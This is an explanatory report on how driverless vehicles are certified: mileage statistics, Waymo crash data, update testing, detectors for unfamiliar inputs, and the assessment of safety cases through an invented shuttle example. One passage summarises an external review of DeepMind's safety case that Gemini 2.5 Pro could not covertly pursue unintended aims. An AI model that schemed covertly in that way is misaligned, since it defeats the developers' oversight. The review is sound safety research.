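The standard can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It may also need extending soon. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless-software company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it cover the latest advances in simulation methods.

Tests on public roads can reveal things that nobody thought to simulate, but the vehicle usually carries a safety driver, who prevents most of the crashes that the software would have caused. A maker that reports 20,000 km without a collision has therefore revealed very little about how safe the software is. The assessor needs a record of every time the driver took over, with the sensor data, so that someone can replay the moment in a qualified simulator and find out what the vehicle would have done without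 the driver.

### How many miles would prove it

It is tempting to skip all this and let the vehicles drive until their record speaks for itself. A short calculation shows how long that would take. Assume that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *m* miles without one is

*P* = *e*^(−*rm*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, the maker needs a record so clean that a system with rate *r* would achieve it only one time in 20. Setting *P* to 1/20 gives

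*m* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is about 275 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

| What the maker wants to show | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed |
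|---|---|---|
| Safer than the US average in 2013, with no fatal crash | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Safer than the average in early 2026, with no fatal crash | 1.02 | 294 million |
| The same, but with one fatal crash on the record | 1.02 | 465 million |
| Twice as safe as the average in early 2026, with no fatal crash | 0.51 | 587 million |

These figures are slightly too low because the US rate counts deaths, while the formula counts crashes, and one crash can kill several people. This kind of demonstration is not feasible for the hospital shuttle. A hundred shuttles would take 25 years to run for ten million hours, and they would have to run for 75 years without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they meet the EU's indicative target.

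### What the largest fleet has shown

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes the most useful record for comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

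| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The mileage is a little short of the 294 million in the formula. The comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it can't show that the fleet has had no fatal crashes. The percentages imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 per cent upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal and 2.9 if all three were, and neither limit is below the US average.

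The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common than deaths. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show an improvement. A certifier may reasonably treat fewer serious injuries as a sign that deaths have fallen too, but that assumes the same faults cause both. A rare fault that is always fatal might hardly affect the injury figures.

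The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 for the human benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. The reduction in rear-end crashes is real but much smaller, and an assessor would want to know how often the Waymo car was in front and whether it had braked unexpectedly.

Waymo explains its method in enough detail for outsiders to question it, and lists the federal report number of each crash so that they can repeat the analysis. For example, the injury benchmark is adjusted upward because people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the improvement about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Other choices are harder to test from outside. To match how police count vehicles, the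 comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it wouldn't include a cyclist who fell while swerving round one. When Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown.

An independent study supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark, so an assessor should find out what each study counted before relying on either.

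None of this evidence transfers easily to another manufacturer or location. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Even among the cities where Waymo operates, the injury rate for human drivers differs by a factor of more than three. The benchmark is also the average driver, whereas British and UN rules call for a careful and competent one.

### Why an update resets part of the count

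The formula assumes that one system drove all the miles, but the maker keeps changing the software, so the miles are spread across many versions. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a fatal crash, with ten software versions each driving 30 million miles. The whole record suggests a fatal crash rate below 1 per 100 million miles, but the current version's own miles show only that its rate is below 10 per 100 million.

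Miles driven by earlier versions are still evidence of a new version's safety if the versions are similar. How much evidence they provide depends on what the maker changed, which the mileage doesn't show. Correcting a speed limit in the map leaves nearly all of the earlier evidence valid, while replacing the perception network may leave very little. A maker that wants to use the earlier miles as evidence therefore has to disclose the changes between versions, the miles and crashes for each, and the tests that compare the new version with the old.

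### What a look inside is worth in miles

An assessor who has read the design, traced hazards through the records and checked the proof of the runtime monitor has some reason to expect a low crash rate before the vehicle drives a mile. Bayesian statistics gives her a way to combine that expectation with the road evidence. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two possibilities. A good system has half the current US rate of fatal crashes, 0.51 per 100 million miles, and a bad one has double, 2.04. Every clean mile favours the good system, and after *m* miles without a fatal crash the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of

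*e*^((2.04 − 0.51) *m* / 100,000,000)

If she starts with even odds that the system is good, she needs 192 million clean miles to be 95 per cent sure of it. If the evidence about internals has already made her 90 per cent sure, she needs only 49 million.

The extra assumption is her starting confidence of 90 per cent. She is in effect claiming that nine out of ten systems whose internals looked this good would be good, and nobody has yet certified enough driverless systems to know. If the evidence justified only even odds, then after 49 million miles she would believe she was 95 per cent sure when she should be only 68 per cent sure. A maker can raise the starting figure by showing her only its best files, so she should set it before she sees the mileage and record what it is based on. She should also lower it after an update that changes the parts she inspected.

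### Performance by situation

Another weakness of a single failure rate is that it averages over conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keeps a separate estimate of a learned component's reliability in each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a vehicle and engineers record its output without letting it affect the driving.

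For each situation, the method also calculates how much of the estimate is uncertainty. With *n* observations and two possible outcomes (the detector found the person or missed her), the usual setting gives an uncertainty of

*u* = 2 / (*n* + 2)

This is 1 when there are no data and shrinks towards 0 as data accumulate. If the detector missed *k* of the *n* people and all miss rates were assumed equally likely at the start, the estimated miss rate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The table applies this to invented results for the shuttle.

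| Situation | People | Missed | Estimated miss rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.0002 |
| Night, rain | 40 | 8 | 21% | 0.05 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 50% (only the starting assumption) | 1 |
| All pooled | 9,040 | 53 | 0.6% | 0.0002 |

The pooled figure looks excellent because nearly all the people appeared on dry days. But suppose that on the hospital road one person in ten appears at night in the rain, the rest appear on dry days, and it never snows. The expected miss rate there is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 21, or about 2.6 per cent, more than four times the pooled figure. The snow row also shows the assessor a gap in the evidence that can't be seen in the pooled row. Herd and colleagues found the same kind of local weaknesses and missing data when they applied the method to a real object detector trained on driving pictures.

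The vehicle's assessment of its situation may be uncertain. If it estimates a 70 per cent probability of rain, the method counts a missed pedestrian as 0.7 of a miss in rain and 0.3 of a miss in dry weather.

The approach depends on how the engineers choose the situations, because it assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. If they divide the domain by weather and light alone, the estimates will not show that a detector misses people with bicycles. Finer divisions leave less data for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and most would be as empty as the snow row. The maker therefore has to disclose how it drew the divisions, what it assumed before it had data, and how it identified cases where the detector missed someone, since the detector's own output does not show them.

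### Inputs the network hasn't learned

The shuttle will sometimes meet conditions that no row covers. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to flag these conditions while the vehicle is driving. A simple detector stores the patterns that the training images produce inside the network, measures how far each new image's pattern is from them, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit.

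Hodge and colleagues explain that a common cause of such alarms is covariate shift, in which the probability *p*(*x*) of an input *x* changes while the correct answer for that input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. At night, for example, a network trained on daytime pictures receives inputs that were rare in training, though a person in them is still a person. The shift can come from the weather, a biased training set, or a fault in the vehicle, such as a camera that has started to blur or a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. An alarm alone doesn't identify the cause, so the maker needs a way to find it.

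False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it examines ten pictures a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, and no hospital would accept a shuttle that stopped that often. The engineers could require five alarms in a row before the shuttle stops, but this delays the response by about half a second, in which the shuttle covers more than 7 m at full speed. Consecutive pictures are also so similar that one false alarm tends to follow another, so the requirement would filter out fewer false alarms than one might expect.

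A certifier should ask for the detector's alarm threshold, its false alarm rate on the actual route, and the unfamiliar inputs the maker tested. A detector that recognises snow may not react to a carnival costume. The maker also needs a plan for responding to alarms. Hodge and colleagues expect an update strategy to cover the immediate action, an assessment of the alarm's impact and the steps to fix the problem. Such alarms can't replace a measured miss rate, so they may be most useful for showing where the maker's data are sparse.

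### Checking the assumptions in service

Approval rests on assumptions about the route, the people and the vehicle. After approval, the maker can compare those assumptions with what happens every day. It helps to agree in advance on what to measure and what result would require reopening the safety case.

| Assumption at approval | What to measure | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects rain above 4 mm an hour and stops its service | Its own record against a nearby weather station | It kept running in heavier rain |
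| The backup takes over about once every 1,000 km | Takeovers, with the place and the cause | 15 takeovers in 5,000 km |
| Most people cross at three known places | A random sample of video | A new crossing place |
| Workshops set up the cameras correctly after repairs | Detection distance before and after | A shorter distance after a new windscreen |

The figure of 15 takeovers comes from the same kind of reasoning as the mileage calculation. If the assumption were right, 5,000 km would bring five takeovers on average, and 15 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 4,000 such periods. Counting frequent minor events can therefore reveal a wrong assumption within weeks, long before there are enough crashes to draw conclusions from.

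A validated detector can still fail if a mechanic refits its camera at a slight angle. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry, a British professional body, criticised the draft safety principles for setting no competence requirements for the people who maintain, repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles.

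Data recorders supply most of this evidence, but what they capture depends on what triggers a recording. Typical triggers are a collision, hard braking or a takeover by the backup. These all miss the most worrying event, in which the shuttle fails to detect a person who then jumps out of the way. Because there is no contact and the software registers no problem, the recorder doesn't save the event. The maker can reduce this gap by also saving short clips at random times, having people or a stronger network review them, and giving passengers and hospital staff an easy way to report near misses. If such an event happens every 200 hours and the recorder saves a random 1 per cent of the driving, the maker can expect to catch one about every 20,000 hours. A fleet of a hundred shuttles would drive that many hours in under three weeks.

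Each record needs the sensor data, the detected objects and their predicted paths, the chosen action, the time, and the software version, so that an investigator can rerun the system's decision. Such data showed that the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian before the Tempe crash.

Under the British Act, the transport secretary must publish a yearly assessment of how the whole self-driving fleet performs, including how far it meets the safety principles. The Act also contains powers to demand data and impose sanctions, but the Department for Transport has not yet decided how to use them. In a parliamentary debate on 25 November 2026, the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that monitoring will continue once the vehicles are on the road, according to Salisbury. An annual report on the whole fleet is too infrequent and too general to catch a fault in one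 vehicle type, so manufacturers have to catch such faults through their own monitoring.

### Reassessing after an update

Recordings from service are also the best material for testing an update, because the maker can run the old and new software on the same scenes and compare the results one by one. Suppose the old detector missed 60 people in 10,000 recorded crossings and the new one misses 45, but 15 of those 45 are people the old one detected. If 12 of those 15 use wheelchairs, the update makes the road more dangerous for wheelchair users even though it makes it safer on average, and the British draft principles would count that against it. The assessor can discover this only if the maker provides the individual results as well as the totals.

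Replaying a recording can test new software only up to the moment when it would have steered or braked differently, because the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Beyond that point, the maker needs a simulator, a track, or a period in shadow mode on the real route. It can then release the update to a few vehicles first, with the monitoring limits from the original approval still in place.

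How much testing the maker should repeat after an update depends on what changed. For a new passenger screen, it may be enough to check that the screen can't affect the driving. After retraining the perception network, the maker should repeat every test that depended on the old network, including the comparison between simulator and track if the simulator produces camera images. The certifier and the maker can agree on which changes require which tests at approval, when neither is in a hurry to release a repair.

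### Widening the permission step by step

Much of the evidence arrives only once the vehicle is in service, so a single yes-or-no decision beforehand is an odd way to certify it. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the certifier instead keep a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context, and revise it as knowledge grows. For the shuttle, the first pair might be "carry passengers" and "hospital road, daylight, dry". The certifier would add dusk, rain and other routes as results came in.

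Their proposal has three stages of testing. Early-phase testing uses laboratories and models, while design changes are still inexpensive. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into real surroundings under close control and deliberately look for situations that make it fail. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the permitted pairs. It checks the system's reliability and whether its criteria for success match those of its users. For example, a shuttle that waits for every pedestrian may do exactly what its designers wanted and still make patients miss their appointments. The system can return to an earlier stage whenever test results show that it needs to.

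Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link. The hazard is landing on a delivery robot. Engineers can set the model's parameters, such as the chance of losing the link, for each context. For illustration, let *p* be the chance of losing the link in any minute, *q* the chance that a robot is underneath, and *n* the length of the flight in minutes. When *np* is small, the risk per flight is roughly *npq*.

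| Context | *p* | *q* | Risk in a ten-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| City, landing anywhere | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 |
| City, landing only on marked roofs | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 in 5,000 |

If the certifier accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000, it can permit flights in the suburb at once. It can permit flights in the city only after a design change that takes the drone to a roof. The maker can use the model to find which change would allow the wider permission, and the certifier can use it to find which numbers to check in service. If the link in the suburb fails 20 times as often as the maker assumed, the risk there rises to 1 in 500 and the permission should lapse.

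Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme with the way the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a medicine for limited uses, then widens those uses as evidence accumulates. They accept that the agency's procedures won't carry over directly. A pill stays chemically the same from one stage to the next, while the shuttle's software may change every month, and each change weakens the evidence for the steps already taken. Patients in a drug trial also agree to take part, whereas the people crossing the hospital road during confirmatory testing don't.

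The scheme also puts pressure on the certifier. Once the hospital depends on a night service, withdrawing permission will be much harder than refusing it at the start, and the maker will always have a reason to wait for more data. The first certificate should therefore set numerical thresholds for narrowing the permission. If a result crosses a threshold, the shuttle should automatically return to its previous limits until the maker has explained the result.

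## Judging the safety case

After an assessor has read the hazard analysis, checked the proofs and watched the track tests, she still has to decide whether the shuttle is safe enough. The new UN rules require the maker to provide a safety case, which explains why the evidence shows that it is, and she tries to find flaws in that explanation.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. For example, a test report showing that a network missed 2 of 8,000 people could be evidence for the claim that the network is good enough for a particular road. The safety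 case would also need an argument for why the result from those 8,000 people should hold for the people on that road next year.

Makers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known notation for such trees, Goal Structuring Notation, in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' club, now maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021). The working group notes that safety arguments are generally inductive, so even good premises only make the conclusion probable. An assessor therefore has to decide how much support is enough.

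### A small safety case

Suppose the maker wants to send the shuttle through the hospital grounds, where people cross wherever they like, at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h). Its top claim is that, with software version 4.2 and in daylight, the shuttle fails to stop in time for fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the people who cross in front of it and are visible from at least 8 m away. Five sub-claims support this top claim. All the figures are invented.

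| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stopping: the shuttle stops within 8 m, even on a wet road | A calculation that gives 5.7 m, and 40 wet track runs, the longest 6.4 m |
| Detection: the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people at 8 m | 2 misses among 8,000 people who crossed in 400 hours of recordings from the site |
| Backup: if the network misses someone, a separate laser scanner stops the shuttle at least 99 times in 100 | 300 track runs with a dummy pedestrian and the network switched off, all successful |
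| Data: the recordings cover the people and weather on the site | Counts by age, walking aid and rainfall, which match a survey at the hospital entrance |
| Version: the results apply to version 4.2 | Test reports with version numbers |

The network missed 2 in 8,000, so at 95 per cent confidence its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The scanner had no failures in 300 runs, so at the same confidence its failure rate is no more than about 1 in 100. The maker multiplies the two limits to get a combined limit of 1 in 100,000.

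All the evidence in the table is true, but the case also depends on an unsupported assumption, and the top claim is false.

### The assessor's procedure

The assessor first checks the scope of the top claim. It leaves out darkness and anyone who appears closer than 8 m, so she checks that other parts of the full safety case deal with them. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful for approval, as in the working group's example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".

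She then compares version numbers and finds that the scanner runs used version 4.1. With only documents, she would have to ask for 300 new runs. With the source code, she can confirm that the scanner's software and everything it depends on are the same in both versions, and decide in the maker's favour by accepting the old runs.

Next she traces each claim to its evidence and checks whether that evidence is relevant. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give an example from a European air traffic safety case. The case offered four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence of a valid design for flight crew training, but three of them stated only that parts of the training had been specified. An assessor who checked only that every claim had some support listed under it would pass that argument. The shuttle's case passes this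 step because each sub-claim has relevant evidence.

It is harder to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false even though its evidence is true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group distinguishes two ways of challenging a case. A rebuttal brings direct evidence against a claim, such as an incident report of a failure said never to have happened. Undercutting accepts the evidence but challenges the inference drawn from it. For example, if a car is travelling at 80 mph, we might infer that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if the road is private. Someone can always think of another way to undercut an inductive argument, so the assessor has to judge which doubts are worth pursuing.

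The group lists six properties to examine, which she applies to the shuttle.

| Property | Question | What it raises here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence cover the whole claim? | The scanner runs used only a standing dummy |
| Dependency | Are the separate strands really independent? | Who decided which people were in the recordings, and how? |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | It omits people who appear closer than 8 m |
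| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The survey describes the recordings, not the network |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this system? | The scanner runs used version 4.1 |
| Robustness | How much could the evidence change before the claim fails? | Four misses instead of two would sink the detection claim |

The engineers compared the network's output with a list of pedestrians that a labelling program had compiled from 400 hours of video. They assumed the list was complete, but nobody had watched the video to count the pedestrians. If the program missed someone, the test could not show whether the network had missed that person too. When the assessor asks about dependency, the maker says it trained the program on the same pictures as the network, so the two probably miss the same people.

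So far the assessor has only a doubt. If she had just the documents, she could record it, the maker could reply that the labelling program is very accurate, and the safety case would probably pass with a comment.

She can see the raw recordings, so she picks 20 hours at random and has two people who haven't seen the list count everyone who crosses and is visible from 8 m. They count 412 people, while the list has 400.

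She then repeats the maker's test, and the network again misses 2 of the 8,000 listed people, so the maker reported its result honestly. When she runs the network on the 12 unlisted people, it misses 9, all of whom were sitting or bending down as they came out from beside parked cars. Repeating the maker's test alone would have falsely reassured her. Even if the network found everyone else in the sample, it missed 9 of 412 people, or 2.2 per cent, which is 22 times the limit. The sample is small, but the true rate is unlikely to be below 1 per cent. For this step she needs the recordings and a way to run the network, but not its weights.

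Even if the scanner really stopped the shuttle 99 times in 100, the combined failure rate would be about 1 in 4,600, which is too high to support the top claim. She also finds a rule in the scanner's source code that merges points less than half a metre apart into one object, and another that ignores parked vehicles. Together, these rules can make the scanner ignore a person low down beside a parked car. She orders 60 track runs in which a seated dummy moves out from beside a parked car, and the shuttle stops in time in 51. With the scanner failing in 15 per cent of these cases, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 300.

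A good assessor might have ordered the same test without the code, because the video already gave reason to suspect the parked cars. With the code, the assessor also learns the cause and knows that changing the dummy's clothes or the weather would have wasted track time.

Finally she records the findings, including what she accepted, so that another assessor can retrace her steps.

| Finding | Basis | What the maker must do |
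|---|---|---|
| The detection claim is false | 20 hours of video and a rerun of the network | Have people correct the list, retrain the network and test it on new recordings |
| The backup claim is false near parked cars | Source code and 60 track runs | Change the merging rule and repeat the runs with seated and standing dummies |
| The older scanner runs are valid for version 4.2 | Comparison of the source code | Nothing, until the scanner software changes |
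| The claim omits people who appear closer than 8 m | Wording of the top claim | Identify the part of the full case that covers them |

The working group advises reviewers to be this specific, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

### A review of a real case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise for a language model. It reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in total.

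DeepMind argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that its model did not have both. The reviewers countered the first claim with accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The damage resulted from access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary controls.

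The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported a narrow claim about the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim about the model in use. The shuttle's maker had generalised in the same way, from people on a list to people on the road. The published case also didn't define severe harm or specify whether the system included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The reviewers had no hazard analysis to read, so they had to make their own. In their view, behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision.

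The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document for a deployment decision or meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard. Their most useful advice is that assessors should analyse the risks themselves before reading the maker's analysis, because it is hard to think of a missing hazard after seeing a tidy list. They add that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

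Some faults can be found from outside a system. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gave a language model only query access to 24 medical models, each with a planted flaw. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses were on the same flaw, the weakest of the reversed effects. A purpose-built audit script found all 24. But these flaws were in the models rather than in a safety argument, and no number of queries to the shuttle's network would have shown that the maker's list was incomplete.

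### What the main methods add

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case from the maker and lists the topics it must address, which assessors can use as a memory aid. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that 9 of 19 practitioners had used checklists, many of them drawn from standards such as UL 4600. The standard also attaches safety performance indicators to claims. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that these indicators measure whether a claim or an assumption holds once the system is in use. For example, the shuttle's maker could count how often the scanner stops the shuttle for a person the network had not reported. This would reveal many of the network's misses within weeks, but not those where the scanner also missed the person.

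AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the learned component. The maker works through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. At the data stage the maker has to justify the accuracy and completeness of its data, so somebody would have had to defend the labelling program. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the work is largely manual, that the evidence is hard to produce, and that AMLAS focuses more on development than on what happens afterwards.

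Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts the pressure on the steps between claims. It allows five kinds of step:

- making an abstract claim concrete
- substituting one claim for another
- splitting a claim into parts
- calculating
- bringing in evidence

In Assurance 2.0, a side claim states why a step in the argument is valid. The shuttle's maker had substituted "people on the list" for "people who crossed". The side claim for that step would have been "the list is complete", with no evidence to support it. The method also keeps defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) in the case, each with an answer or an explicit decision to accept the remaining risk. The goal is confidence that no credible new information would overturn, which is a demanding standard for a neural network on a public road.

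Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to split a claim without leaving something out. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the driving-software company Wayve, propose dividing the case into requirements, testing and operation, then asking about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each. Under "measurement", someone might well have thought about the labels, but they might instead have written about how accurately the test track measures distance.

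Defeaters, which are arguments that challenge the safety case, can also be for show. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used them, but according to the study, people writing a safety case can present ordinary claims as defeaters, which might artificially raise confidence. An assessor should check whether any defeater in the file led the maker to change something.

### Cases for newer AI systems

Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of modern AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and the system's owner may have no control over an outside supplier's updates to the model. There may also be no certified system to compare the new one with. A maker can show that its shuttle is no worse than the hospital's old minibus service, but nobody ever certified the minibuses as safe in the same sense.

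They propose categories for claims, arguments and evidence, with templates for combining them and four patterns for recurring problems such as model updates. They illustrate the approach with a government system that evaluates tenders. This is a fair test of whether the templates suit a real organisation, but it can't show that they work for a vehicle, where a mistake could mean missing a pedestrian rather than giving a bidder a bad score.

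In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles driven by vision-language-action models that also take instructions from people. A passenger might tell such a vehicle to reverse when someone is standing behind it. They give one pattern for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. To support the second, they extend the usual hazard analysis to cover safe events. This is sensible because a vehicle could satisfy the first pattern by refusing every instruction.

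They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a research model. They listed five functions and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and built a safety case from the results. The case covers SimLingo in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, so it shows that the patterns can organise a case for one model in simulation. They did not test a real vehicle, compare the patterns with another method or ask independent assessors to challenge the finished case. They leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, contradictory inputs and uncertainty to future work, although an assessor would expect most of the problems to arise there.

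Their procedure searches the system's documents for evidence to support each claim at the bottom of the tree. This step deserves particular suspicion because no other step searches for evidence against the claims. An assessor who receives a case made this way has to do that search herself.

### Do people only look for what they want to find?

The best-known objection to safety cases is that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this objection most forcefully. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias. Leveson recommends that engineers set out to show that the system is unsafe, which is the attitude Barrett and colleagues adopted.

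Published cases give her some support. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases with no defeaters. It ended up with six usable arguments, including its own.

Defenders reply that a method can make people write down their doubts. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, built a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The case took 91.9 working days to build and recorded 105 doubts, called defeaters. CERN's experts confirmed ten that the public documents did not cover in detail, and their review revealed six relevant ones that the team had dismissed or missed. The doubts also helped the team find connections between subsystems. For instance, the parts that absorb the beam are strong enough for a normal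 beam, but they rely on another subsystem to keep it normal.

This is good evidence that looking for defeaters turns up real ones. It is weaker evidence for safety cases themselves, because nobody spent the same 92 days on an ordinary hazard analysis for comparison. People at CERN may also have known about doubts that are missing from the public documents. Three of the four people who built the case work for a company that specialises in building safety cases.

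### Paperwork in place of analysis

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The actual one left many hazards open or unclassified. The people involved largely assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as paperwork, and an independent adviser who took part didn't stop them.

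Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, proportionate to the risk, easy to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. That seems the right response, though a new name won't help much if the writers still make that assumption. For the shuttle, the assessor could ask the engineers what they changed because of the safety case. If they can't name anything, they probably wrote it after making all the decisions.

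Length makes a safety case harder to judge. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers have to find the argument in documents that may run to hundreds of pages, and whose writers may assume that the reader knows the system as well as they do.

Having more people review a safety case does not guarantee a better result either. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* describes a project in which developers, operators and users all argued for and against a service's dependability, and the service still failed during the experiment. But the project had no similar service without this review for comparison, so it is unclear how many failures the review prevented.

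### Assessors who disagree

ExamAI, a German research project, held workshops with industry, accident insurers and standards experts on using safety cases to certify autonomous machines. According to Adler and Klaes, one of the main concerns was the lack of objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict, but the workshops did not measure whether they do.

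The available measurements cover smaller judgements than the final verdict, such as whether a piece of reasoning is faulty. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases and marked the faulty reasoning.

| Safety case | Faults marked by reviewer A | Faults marked by reviewer B | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 |
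| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic across the whole of Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The reviewers disagreed a little less than the figures suggest, because in the first case reviewer A stopped marking a recurring kind of fault after a few instances. But each reviewer also found two misleading passages in that case, and they were not the same two. The study had only two reviewers and wasn't designed to measure consistency. Still, a certifier who relied on either reviewer alone would have missed a lot that the other found.

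Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed ratings by two experts of defeaters that an AI had written for two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the CERN system. The experts scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for it. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

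where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For the stated reasons in the cruise-control case, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 0.56. Chance alone would give 0.57, so kappa is about −0.02. Their best result, for location, was 0.44. Kappa is a harsh measure when nearly all the scores fall into two of three categories, as they did here, and the experts were rating single doubts, not deciding whether to approve a car. Even so, it is uncomfortable that two specialists could not agree better than chance on whether a doubt came with a good reason.

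Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to score defeaters more consistently. That is useful, but software that learns from examples on which experts agreed can't show who was right when they disagreed. Reducing the whole safety case to one confidence figure doesn't solve the problem either. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on such techniques when deciding whether to deploy a critical system.

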